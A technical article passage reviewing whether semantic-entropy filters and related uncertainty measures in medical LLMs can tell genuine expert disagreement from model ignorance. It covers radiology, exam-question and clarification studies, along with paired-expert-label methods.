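The spread of a model's answers poorly predicts where experts disagree, but medical researchers already propose using it to decide which answers a clinician sees. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". In tests on radiology images and specialist exam questions, such gates removed many wrong answers but let through wrong answers that the model gave repeatedly. We can't tell from these tests how many of the rejected cases doctors would also have disagreed on.

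### 706 questions about medical images

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models that can interpret images, on 706 questions. Of these, 500 came from VQA-Med 2019, a public benchmark built on a teaching archive, with 125 in each of four categories: imaging method, plane, organ, and abnormality. The other 206 asked for the diagnosis in images from routine hospital examinations.

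Each model answered every question 15 times and then grouped its own answers by meaning. The researchers graded a separate low-temperature answer, as Farquhar and colleagues had done. The filter withheld any question with an entropy above a threshold of either 0.6 or 0.3. The researchers calculated entropy with base-10 logarithms, so these thresholds equal 1.38 and 0.69 nats.

The 5–3–2 split over the biopsy, at 1.03 nats, would pass the looser threshold and fail the stricter one. The looser threshold removes very little, since even fifteen answers split 4–4–4–3 among four diagnoses pass, with a base-10 entropy of 0.599. The stricter one rejects an 8–7 split between two opposite answers but accepts 9–6.

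| Model and threshold | Questions answered | Correct | Wrong answers let through | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no filter | 706 | 51.7% | 341 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 499 | 65.9% | 170 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 334 | 76.3% | 79 | 110 |
| GPT-4.1, no filter | 706 | 54.8% | 319 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 626 | 60.4% | 248 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 499 | 68.3% | 158 | 46 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages that Wienholt and colleagues give for each type of question. Two totals in the article are probably misprints. It gives 62.9 percent for GPT-4o at 0.6 and 63.8 percent for GPT-4.1 at 0.3, but its results for the separate datasets and the gains it reports imply 65.9 and 68.3 percent, which the table uses.

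For GPT-4o, the strict filter removed 77 percent of the wrong answers but also 30 percent of the right ones. For GPT-4.1, it removed only half of the wrong answers, because its answers varied less. So the researchers advise setting a separate threshold for each model.

Much of GPT-4o's accuracy gain came from dropping questions about abnormalities. On VQA-Med, GPT-4o answered only 13.6 percent of the 125 abnormality questions correctly, and the strict filter kept just 11 of them, compared with 114 of the 125 questions about the imaging method. If the filter had kept the same number of questions in each category but picked them at random, accuracy would still have risen from 59 to about 73 percent, two thirds of the way to the 79 percent it actually reached. A clinic could also have skipped the sampling, which cost about $0.72 per question, and refused all questions about abnormalities. GPT-4o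 would then have answered 375 questions with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 305 at 79 percent with the filter.

The abnormality questions most resemble diagnosis, and the filter was of little use on them. Of the 11 answers it kept from GPT-4o, 4 were right. Of the 31 it kept from GPT-4.1, only 3 were right, a lower share than with no filter. Wienholt and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that general-purpose models of this kind are not ready to diagnose on their own.

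### Were the rejected images hard for radiologists?

GPT-4o's answers may have varied on the 114 rejected abnormality questions because it could not identify what the images showed, or because radiologists would also have disagreed about them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because its datasets contain only one final answer per question. A radiologist validated the reference answers in VQA-Med, and four radiologists confirmed each hospital diagnosis by consensus.

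A consensus diagnosis looks the same in the data whether all four radiologists agreed from the start or two of them first made a different diagnosis and then yielded to the others. In the second case, the filter would reject the question if GPT-4o split its answers between the two diagnoses. If GPT-4o consistently gave the diagnosis that the two radiologists abandoned, the grading would count a defensible reading as an error.

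Ignorance is the more likely explanation for most of the rejections, because GPT-4o was rarely right about abnormalities. Missing information may explain others. The models saw a single two-dimensional image, whereas a radiologist reading a CT or MRI scan can look through the whole stack. Some of the spread in the answers could therefore reflect ambiguity that the rest of the scan would resolve.

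Settling the matter would require several independent readings of each image. The *CheXthought* dataset (2026) has between 2 and 36 readings for each of 22,712 chest X-rays. Agreement between readers (kappa) was 0.92 for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) but 0.44 for lung opacity (a patch that looks whiter than it should). With such data, researchers could check whether a filter rejects more of the images that readers disagreed on, even among questions that are equally hard for the model. However, the dataset averages only about two readings per image, and *CheXthought* attributes most of the disagreement to loosely defined labels.

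Reviewers can also mistake a difference of opinion for a hallucination. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* found one hallucination in 1,425 reports written by radiologists, and on inspection it was a reviewer's own interpretation of a doubtful finding. Some of the 77 hallucinations that reviewers counted in reports by MedGemma, Google's medical model, could also be differences of opinion, but a ratio of 77 to 1 is too large for that to explain most of them.

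### Exam questions with one best answer

The filter has performed better on written exam questions. In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 1,670 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, ten times each. The questions came from a private database that is unlikely to have been in the model's training data. GPT-4o answered about half of them correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own wording.

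Three specialists then checked a random sample of 105 questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 when measured against their judgements of which answers were right, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.57.

These results provide little evidence about contested cases. The researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions, most of them in the "single best answer" format, to take a short written reply. Exam writers try to make one option clearly better than the rest, so the questions come close to the condition under which high entropy guarantees an error. The study supports using the filter on questions about established medical knowledge, where varied answers probably mean that the model is guessing.

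The figure of 0.97 should be treated with some caution. The preprint *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* breaks down the specialists' verdicts by the number of groups the answers formed. When all ten answers fell into one group, the specialists judged the group's meaning correct 90 percent of the time, but they judged the lowest-perplexity answer, which comes from the same group, correct only 57 percent of the time. If every answer in a group means the same thing, those figures should match. Either the specialists applied two standards or the program grouped answers with different meanings. The second is quite possible, since the grouping was fully right for only 30 percent of the questions.

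Other specialties may also give worse results. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested semantic entropy on GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models across a range of clinical fields. The models were accurate and well calibrated on average, but semantic entropy separated their right answers from their wrong ones poorly, in some cases worse than it did for smaller open models. Results also varied by specialty.

### When the model reads correctly and the tests conflict

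*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating a model's own mistakes from conflict in the medical evidence. In the study, Llama 3.3 70B had to extract the degree of narrowing in each of five arteries from written reports of coronary CT scans, using a six-step scale from 0 percent to fully blocked.

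The researchers looked for two kinds of failure. In an extraction error, the model's category differs from the one a radiologist chose after reading the same report. In a clinical discordance, the category taken from the CT report conflicts with a later invasive angiogram about whether the artery is seriously obstructed. An invasive angiogram, an X-ray taken after a doctor injects dye through a catheter, is the reference standard for this diagnosis.

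Their best measure of uncertainty was the gap in probability between the model's two most likely tokens, taken at the least certain point of its answer. A small gap means that the model nearly chose a different category. The researchers started from a prediction based on the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium and the artery concerned, and then added this measure:

| | Extraction error | Clinical discordance |
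|---|---|---|
| Arteries | 1,077 | 1,641 |
| Share with the failure | 10.2% | 29.0% |
| AUC without uncertainty | 0.805 | 0.618 |
| AUC with uncertainty | 0.862 | 0.625 |
| Gain (95% interval) | 0.057 (0.029 to 0.087) | 0.007 (−0.004 to 0.017) |

Uncertainty helped to find extraction errors, but on its own it reached an AUC (the same as AUROC) of only 0.58. It did not significantly help to find discordance.

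For 138 arteries, the researchers had both the radiologist's category and an angiogram. The CT and the angiogram conflicted on 42 of these. The model read the report correctly for 38 of those 42 (90 percent) and for 84 of the 96 arteries on which the tests agreed (88 percent). In this small sample, then, the model misread the report about as often whether or not the tests conflicted.

Llama also rated how ambiguous each report was, from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its answer. The odds of discordance rose by 19 percent for each standard deviation increase in this rating, a weak association that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But adding the rating raised the AUC by only 0.012. The rating was also higher where the model had made extraction errors, so it does not identify only cases with conflicting medical evidence.

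This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the biopsy. The study did not use semantic entropy, and it compared two tests, whereas a study of ambiguity would compare two readers. CT tends to overestimate narrowing, and a clearly worded report gives a language model no sign that the scan may be wrong. The prompt also removed some of the radiologists' uncertainty by instructing the model to record a range such as "mild to moderate stenosis" as the milder category, so a hedged report could still produce a confident answer.

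Some of the 110 extraction errors may reflect expert disagreement. Only one of three radiologists reread each report, and nobody resolved differences of interpretation. Of the 110 errors, 103 were off by a single category, and a second radiologist might have agreed with the model on some of them. Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate extraction errors from expert disagreement.

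### Errors that every sample repeats

Stable errors pass the filter in medicine, as elsewhere. In one of the radiology examples, GPT-4o wrongly answered "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero. Queries that leave out important facts also produce many wrong answers. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) withheld some symptoms from 1,034 diagnostic queries. Five models that answered without asking for the missing details ranked the exact diagnosis first in at most 11 percent of cases. If a model gives the same wrong diagnosis every time it answers such a query, the filter misses both the error and the resolvable ambiguity that led to it.

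How often a model's sampled answers agree but are wrong depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a system that draws eight answers to a multiple-choice question and looks up medical literature if they differ. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam benchmark, and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4 percent). With a small model trained for medical reasoning, the share was 6.2 percent. On a set of expert-level questions, Qwen3-8B's answers were unanimous less often, but 79 percent of the unanimous ones were wrong.

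These percentages limit what any threshold can achieve. Every unanimous vote has an entropy of zero, so even the strictest filter accepts all of them. On MedQA, that filter could not bring the error rate among Qwen3-8B's accepted answers below 13.4 percent, and on the expert-level questions, most of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, call such a limit a "risk floor". They set thresholds to meet a target error rate on one group of questions and tested them on another. On biomedical questions, no entropy-based method could keep Ministral 8B's error rate at or below 15 percent while still letting it answer a useful share of the questions. They warn that a high AUROC does not rule this out, since it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while a clinic with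 a strict safety target relies only on the answers with the lowest uncertainty scores.

Both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their exact rates don't carry over to the best current systems. But the problem seems to persist in larger models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested seven mostly non-medical benchmarks and found that for between 39 and 99 percent of the questions with hallucinated answers, all the sampled responses fell into one meaning group. With GPT-5.4, the standard semantic entropy score had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62.

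The 99 percent came from summaries of financial texts, and part of it is probably due to a grouping error. The program grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and two long summaries that differ in one company name can have almost identical embeddings. Consistent with this, a version that used degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups reached 0.75 on the same summaries, while the standard score was at chance.

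Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such failures are inherent in the approach. They hold that the main uncertainty methods for language models are forms of unsupervised clustering, which groups items by similarity without information about which are correct. A tight cluster of answers shows only that the model is consistent.

The questions that get flagged depend largely on the method. On a set of science questions, one study compared the tenth that semantic entropy ranked as most uncertain with the tenth that a related graph-based measure picked out. Based on the reported overlap, the two lists had only about 24 percent of their questions in common.

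Chen and colleagues consider the objection that uncertainty is supposed to measure a model's belief. If a model firmly believes something false, a good measure should indicate confidence, and the fault lies with the model. They reply that such a score is "an accomplice to the error" when people use it as a safeguard. That is a fair criticism of how medical papers use the score, but less fair to its designers, who excluded stable errors from the start. Calling the methods "just" clustering also goes too far, because when a question has one right answer, a wide spread over several clusters guarantees that the model gives that answer too little probability.

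Chen and colleagues have a weaker reply to critics who say that many open-ended questions have no single true answer. They respond that the underlying claims in medicine are still true or false, and that a prescribed dose, for example, is either safe or toxic. This works for many doses and for the drug's target protein, but not for atypia, where expert panels revise their own readings. Chen and colleagues propose testing uncertainty methods against verified answers, and they accept that the usual metrics have no clear meaning where the truth is debatable. Such tests would catch stable errors but leave out the contested cases, as the exam questions in women's health largely did.

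### What each mistake costs

A filter that can only accept or reject has four possible outcomes:

| | Answers vary, so the filter rejects | Answers agree, so the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | A fabrication is caught, or a lucky right answer lost | The answer is right, or it is a stable error |
| Several defensible answers | A contested case is discarded as a hallucination | One reading appears as if it were settled |

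If the model has learned the pathologists' 5–3–2 split over the biopsy and the strict filter rejects its answers, the slide goes to one pathologist, who gives one reading. The variation in the model's answers was a useful warning that a second pathologist might well read the slide differently, and the filter has discarded it. A label such as "possible hallucination" makes this worse by suggesting a software fault when the right response is a second opinion. False alarms also take up reviewers' time, as Pawar and colleagues note.

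The design of some medical software confuses genuine ambiguity with ignorance. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) presents a system that asks a model several times for a list of possible diagnoses, pools the lists and treats high entropy in the pool as epistemic uncertainty. But if the model gives the same three diagnoses every time, each makes up a third of the pool, and the entropy is the highest possible for three diagnoses. The system would therefore fail to distinguish a model that consistently reports a real three-way dispute from one that is guessing.

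The opposite mistake is to treat a fabrication as genuine ambiguity. If a clinician is shown three invented protein names under the heading "experts differ", all three seem more credible and the clinician sees little reason to look up the answer, although a reference work would settle it in a minute. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which erroneous suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had been trained to use AI. The trial did not test suggestions labelled as matters of expert disagreement, so the effect of such a label is unknown.

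Which mistake to risk depends on their relative costs and on how many flagged cases are really contested. Let q be the probability that a flagged case is contested, a the cost of discarding a contested case, and b the cost of excusing a fabrication. Treating the case as contested has the lower expected cost when

(1 − q) b < q a, or q > b / (a + b)

If mistaking a fabrication for a genuine dispute is four times as harmful as the reverse, a flagged answer should be treated as a dispute only when q is above 0.8. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, q was 0.34 when 50 of them were ambiguous and 0.91 when 500 were. The quiz app should therefore treat a flagged answer as a probable fabrication, while the pathology service should treat it as a probable dispute.

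## Which methods can tell ambiguity from ignorance?

A pathology service that treats every flagged answer as a probable dispute between experts will sometimes excuse a model's guess. To tell the two apart, it needs evidence beyond the distribution of the model's answers. Researchers have tried adding clearer versions of the question, the model's own earlier answers, a classifier trained on questions labelled ambiguous by people, and independent readings of the same case by several experts. Clearer questions cost little but help only when the wording caused the ambiguity. Repeated expert readings cost far more, but they can separate ambiguity from ignorance, and methods that use them have mathematical guarantees.

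### Clarifying the question

Some questions have several answers because people can read them in several ways. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model may alternate between the two names because it knows both films or because it is guessing.

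Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate these possibilities by asking clearer versions of the question. A language model writes the clarifications, such as "in the 1967 film". The model under test answers each version ten times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. The entropy of the pooled answers then splits into two parts:

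H(pooled) = [H(pooled) − average H within a version] + average H within a version

The part in brackets is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification. Hou and colleagues count it as ambiguity, because it is large when the answer depends on the version of the question. They treat the other part, the variation that remains after the question is clear, as a rough estimate of ignorance. An ensemble uses the same formula but keeps the question fixed and varies the model, so its mutual information measures ignorance instead of ambiguity.

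| Question and model | Pooled entropy | Between versions (ambiguity) | Within a version (ignorance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake, model knows both films | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Snake, model guesses evenly between the two names | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Drug's target, question already clear | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Biopsy, question already clear | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |

The method tells the two models apart on the snake question, but it gives the biopsy and drug questions the same result. "How would you classify this biopsy?" is clearly worded, so the method counts all the variation in the answers as ignorance, even if the model has learned exactly how pathologists divide. This follows from Hou and colleagues' stated assumption that unclear input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

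They tested the method on 200 questions from AmbigQA and on AmbigInst, a set of deliberately vague instructions that they generated with ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 gave the answers. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones:

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
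| Clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Reference clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The difference between the last two rows shows that the results depend heavily on the quality of the clarifications. AmbigQA notes that many of its ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages, and a model that misses an ambiguity will not write clarifications for it. The reference clarifications may also make the method look better than it is, since only the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA come with several of them.

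### Degrees of similarity

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep the clarifications but drop the yes-or-no grouping of answers. Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, embeds each answer and puts the similarity of every pair in a matrix. It divides the matrix by the number of answers, so that its eigenvalues sum to one as probabilities do, and takes the entropy of those eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated answers (s = 0) have an entropy of 0.69, just as two separate groups would. If s is 0.8, the entropy is only 0.33.

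The entropy then splits, as before, into a part between clarifications, which measures ambiguity, and a part within each clarification, which measures ignorance. For the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", one clarification asks about teams and another about players. If a model always answers "the New York Yankees" to the first and "Yogi Berra" to the second, all of its entropy is between clarifications, so the method attributes it to ambiguity and none to ignorance.

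With Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Spectral Uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.69 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.63 for the method of Hou and colleagues. With the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, both methods scored about 0.60. On AmbigInst, Spectral Uncertainty reached 0.86 with both models, a clear improvement. AmbigInst's vague instructions are designed to be easy to spot, so the AmbigQA figures are probably a better guide to how the method would do on questions from real users. Spectral Uncertainty needs up to 100 answers per question, ten for each of up to ten clarifications.

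Both studies mainly test the ambiguity part of the score. Walha and colleagues also show that the total score predicts wrong answers well, but neither study checks whether the variation within a version measures ignorance. A clinic would need that check before dismissing an answer as a guess.

### Ignorance inside the ambiguity score

The ambiguity part can be wrong because it depends on what the model knows. If a model has heard only of the 2016 film, it may answer "Scarlett Johansson" whichever film the clarification names. Its answers then don't differ between versions, so the ambiguity score is zero even though the question is still ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) calls this suppression. The opposite error is inflation, when a model gives different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing. If it names protein A when asked what the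 drug binds and protein B when asked for the drug's molecular target, a question with one right answer appears ambiguous.

Nahum and colleagues' method generates clarifications of the question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, without using answers. They prove that leaving out the answers loses nothing in the ideal case, where each reading of the question has one answer and no two readings share an answer. The method can also detect ambiguity that doesn't change the answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the difference could matter for a follow-up question.

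Averaged over three benchmarks, the AUROC for detecting ambiguity rose from 0.609 with answers to 0.633 without them, and the method produced 4 to 26 times less text. The reduction in text is more impressive than the gain in accuracy, since a detector at 0.63 still ranks a clear question above an ambiguous one more than a third of the time. The model's ignorance can also still affect the result, because a model without knowledge of the 1967 film is unlikely to generate it as a clarification.

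Tang and colleagues, by contrast, measure this dependence on the model. They distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a given model can produce. A model should clarify which film the user means if it can answer for both, but clarifying would achieve little if it can answer for only one.

The CircleClar method starts by asking the model several times for every plausible answer. For each candidate, the model writes a clarification that should make that answer the only correct one, then answers the clarified question several times. The candidate survives if it is the most frequent answer and its share passes a threshold. If several candidates survive, the system can ask the user for clarification. If one survives, it can answer, and if none does, it can decline. On questions in ordinary language, CircleClar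 recovered the answers available to a model better than asking for a list did. It was best in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, some of which used database queries.

A model that returns to the same answer is consistent but may still be wrong. A model guessing at the drug's target might write "Which protein in the B family does the drug target?" and then answer "protein B". An error that the model makes consistently could go undetected in the same way.

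A proof in the paper also shows why clarification cannot settle the biopsy. Tang and colleagues prove that answers and clarifications match one to one, provided that every valid answer has a clarification that makes it the only correct answer. The snake question meets this condition. The biopsy does not if the cells support several readings, because no honest rewording would make "atypical" the only correct one. If pathologists disagree only because they use different definitions, a clarification could help by specifying how much abnormal tissue counts as cancer. A clarification method can therefore find some resolvable ambiguity, but it may classify genuine ambiguity as ignorance.

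### Showing the model its earlier answers

Iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no clarifications. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe it, the method prompts the model for an answer, repeats the question with that answer included in the prompt, and measures how much later answers depend on earlier ones. It assumes that earlier answers in the prompt won't change the model's probabilities if the model has learned several valid answers, but will change them if it lacks the knowledge to answer.

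Suppose a model's first answers split 5–3–2 on both the biopsy question and the drug question. If its second answers about the biopsy split 5–3–2 regardless of the first, the mutual information between first and second answers is zero. If it always repeats its first answer about the drug, the mutual information is 1.03 nats, the full entropy of the answers. In this ideal case, the method separates the two examples.

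Iterative prompting has done badly in practice. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested how well six uncertainty scores predict wrong answers. On their measure, a score of 0 means declining questions at random, and 1 means declining all the questions the model would get wrong before any it would get right. With Qwen3-14B, iterative prompting scored 0.01 on AmbigQA and 0.20 on TriviaQA, while semantic entropy scored 0.42 and 0.64. Tomov and colleagues had also found that iterative prompting performed worse on questions with several answers.

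One likely explanation is that models react to an earlier answer for reasons unrelated to ignorance. A model that knows all three parts of the fire triangle may say "fuel" after reading "heat" to avoid repetition, so its second answer depends on the first even though it knows the subject. Another model may repeat whatever the prompt contains. Conversely, a model with a stable error gives the same wrong answer regardless of the earlier one, so it appears well informed.

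### Predicting ambiguity separately

Instead of inferring ambiguity from the answers, a developer can train a classifier to recognise it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues did so with questions that already carried ambiguity labels. They first compared how well individual features of Llama 3.1 8B identified the ambiguous questions. Some features came from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes an answer:

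| Feature | AmbigQA | TriviaQA | NCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Activations, middle layer | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Number of meaning groups | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

On AmbigQA, the activations contain information about ambiguity that the sampled answers do not, but this advantage nearly disappears on the other datasets. NCQA, the most similar of the three to the biopsy case, consists of clearly worded yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" No feature in the table exceeds 0.60 on NCQA. It has only 234 training questions, so a larger set might give better results. A classifier trained on AmbigQA may have learned to recognize vague questions, which would not help with a clear question about a contested case.

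The next step is to use the predicted ambiguity when estimating whether an answer is wrong. The researchers train two small networks, called gated experts, which learn how uncertainty relates to error on clear and on ambiguous questions respectively. If the classifier gives a question a probability a of being ambiguous, the combined estimate is

error score = (1 − a) × (score for clear questions) + a × (score for ambiguous questions)

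A high entropy can then raise the estimated risk a great deal for a clear question and very little for an ambiguous one. The results for Qwen3-14B, on the same scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Dataset and uncertainty features | No ambiguity signal | Predicted ambiguity | Dataset's ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
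| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Predicted ambiguity improved semantic entropy considerably but added little once the error predictor had all six scores. Oddly, the predictions often helped more than the labels they were meant to reproduce. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the classifier's output may partly reflect how hard a question is for the model. On TriviaQA, predicted ambiguity raised iterative prompting's score from 0.20 to 0.57, while the labels left it at 0.20. This supports the second explanation, but those labels came from a language model and may simply have been poor.

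The Pac-Man question, which has two acceptable answers, shows that the approach is promising but fragile. A related version of the method adds a term for ambiguity to the error score, which lowered the question's predicted chance of error from 74 percent to 0.0 percent. But the classifier gave the question only a 53 percent probability of being ambiguous, compared with 44 percent for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one right answer.

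On NCQA, the dataset's labels raised the score to about 0.97, but only because either answer to a contested question counted as correct. Knowing that a question was contested therefore meant knowing that the model had got it right. A doctor deciding how to treat a patient can't assume that the model's answer is right just because the question is contested.

### What a second label adds

A classifier can only reproduce the labels it learned from, so someone still has to identify the contested cases. The most direct way is to have more than one expert read each case. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to show why one reading is not enough.

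Suppose a model gives every scan a 50 percent chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be a borderline case on which doctors divide evenly, or half the scans may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't distinguish them. With one label per scan, half the labels are positive in both cases, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Collecting more scans with one label each would not help tell the two cases apart.

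Two independent labels per scan do reveal the difference:

| Scans to which the model gives 50% | Both labels positive | Labels differ | Both positive, minus 0.5² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan divides doctors evenly | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Doctors lean 80–20, half the scans each way | 34% | 32% | 0.09 |
| Half clearly positive, half clearly negative | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |

Let q be the share of doctors who would call a particular scan positive. A single label has probability q of being positive, so single labels reveal only the average of q over the scans, which is 0.5 in every row. Two independent labels are both positive with probability q², so pairs also reveal the average of q². Subtracting the square of the average leaves the variance:

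average of q² − (average of q)² = variance of q

This variance is the model's average squared error. Suppose the model predicts 50 percent for every scan. If half the scans are clear positives and half are clear negatives, each prediction is off by 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.5², or 0.25. If doctors split evenly on every scan, each prediction is right and the error is zero. Pairs of labels therefore measure how far the model is from the experts, which can't be measured from the model's own answers or from one label per scan, however many scans are labeled.

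### Learning to predict pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this arithmetic into a training method. It compares the model to a student who may look at someone else's answer. A student who knows the subject gains nothing by looking, so the amount a student gains shows how much they did not know.

The training data contain two independent answers to each question, and the model learns to predict both, one after the other. When someone later uses the model, it first assigns an answer y its ordinary probability, p(y). The system then shows it y as though an expert had just given that answer, and the model assigns y a new probability, p(y | y). The estimated squared error is

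V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

For the scans that divide doctors evenly, one positive reading doesn't change the probability that the next will be positive, so p(y | y) stays at 0.5 and V is 0.5 × 0 = 0. If the scans are all clear but the model can't read them, a second doctor would always agree with the first, so p(y | y) is 1 and V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The same steps distinguish the biopsy, where experts disagree, from the drug, where the model doesn't know the answer. A well-trained model assigns "atypical" a probability of 0.5, and still does when given one pathologist's answer of "atypical", because the next pathologist may well disagree. It also assigns protein A a probability of 0.5, but this rises to 1 when it is given an expert's answer of protein A. Johnson and colleagues define confidence as p(y) divided by p(y | y), which is 1 for "atypical" and 0.5 for protein A. They prove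 that if the model is calibrated on pairs of expert answers, the chance that no expert would ever give the model's answer is at most one minus the average confidence. That limit is zero for the biopsy and 50 percent for the drug.

Iterative prompting also shows a model its own earlier answer, but an ordinary model hasn't learned how much one expert's answer should change its prediction of the next expert's answer. A model can learn this by training on pairs of real expert answers to the same question.

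Johnson and colleagues tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with labels from at least 50 people each. They trained on random pairs of labels and used the full sets to calculate the true squared error. They also made a harder version by adding categories and scrambling the middle of each picture:

| Method | Estimated error | True error | Estimated, harder version | True, harder version |
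|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate didn't change when its true error nearly tripled, because all eight networks failed in similar ways. Pair prediction's estimates stayed close to the truth, and its labels were no less accurate.

The researchers also trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π. A digit can be described correctly in many ways, so an answer can have a low probability even when the model has learned the digit. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model gave "That's an even number" a probability of 2.5 percent, which rose to 4.8 percent when the prompt included the same statement from a supposed expert. The ratio of the two probabilities gave a confidence of 0.53, about right for a guess between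 odd and even. Filtering answers by this confidence worked as well as or better than grouping them by meaning. However, some malformed answers received confidence values far above 1, which a calibrated model would never produce.

That language model had only 19 million parameters, and its paired answers came from a program whose output was always true. The experiment shows that the method can work on text, but not that it would work on a large model answering medical questions.

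### From pairs to panels

Ahdritz and colleagues' approach does not require retraining the model. They define a standard called higher-order calibration. When an ordinary calibrated model predicts 50 percent, the true average over all cases that receive this prediction is 50 percent. A higher-order calibrated model also predicts the mix of cases behind that average, for example that all of them divide experts evenly or that half are clear positives and half clear negatives. They prove that such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average aleatoric uncertainty over all cases that receive the same prediction.

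A clinic could check a model against this standard by gathering biopsies on which its answers split about 5–3–2 among the same three diagnoses, in the same order, and having two pathologists read each one independently. Suppose their readings also average 5–3–2. If every biopsy is contested in those proportions, the pathologists will agree on 38 percent of them. If each biopsy has a clear diagnosis that the model can't identify, they will agree on all of them. An agreement rate of 90 percent would mean that most of the model's spread comes from ignorance.

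Two expert labels per case are enough to estimate some measures of ambiguity. For yes-or-no cases, Ahdritz and colleagues use 4q(1 − q), where q is the probability that an expert answers yes. This is twice the chance that two experts disagree. Shannon entropy, the measure behind semantic entropy, needs more labels per case. In Ahdritz and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10H, estimates of human disagreement improved with more labels per image, and going beyond two clearly helped.

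Larger panels also require more cases. With four diagnoses, two readers can produce 10 different tallies and five readers can produce 56. The general bound in the paper requires about 2,000 cases per group with two readers, and 8,400 with five, to estimate the distribution of tallies to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. These are worst-case figures, and a real study might need far fewer, but few clinics have thousands of biopsies on which a model gives the same split.

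The guarantee also applies to the group, not to each case. Suppose that half the scans that the model scores at 50 percent are contested, and the other half are clear but unreadable to the model. Pairs of labels then give a variance of 0.125. From this, the model can correctly estimate that half its uncertainty is ignorance, but it can't identify the contested scans unless it finds a feature that distinguishes them from the clear ones.

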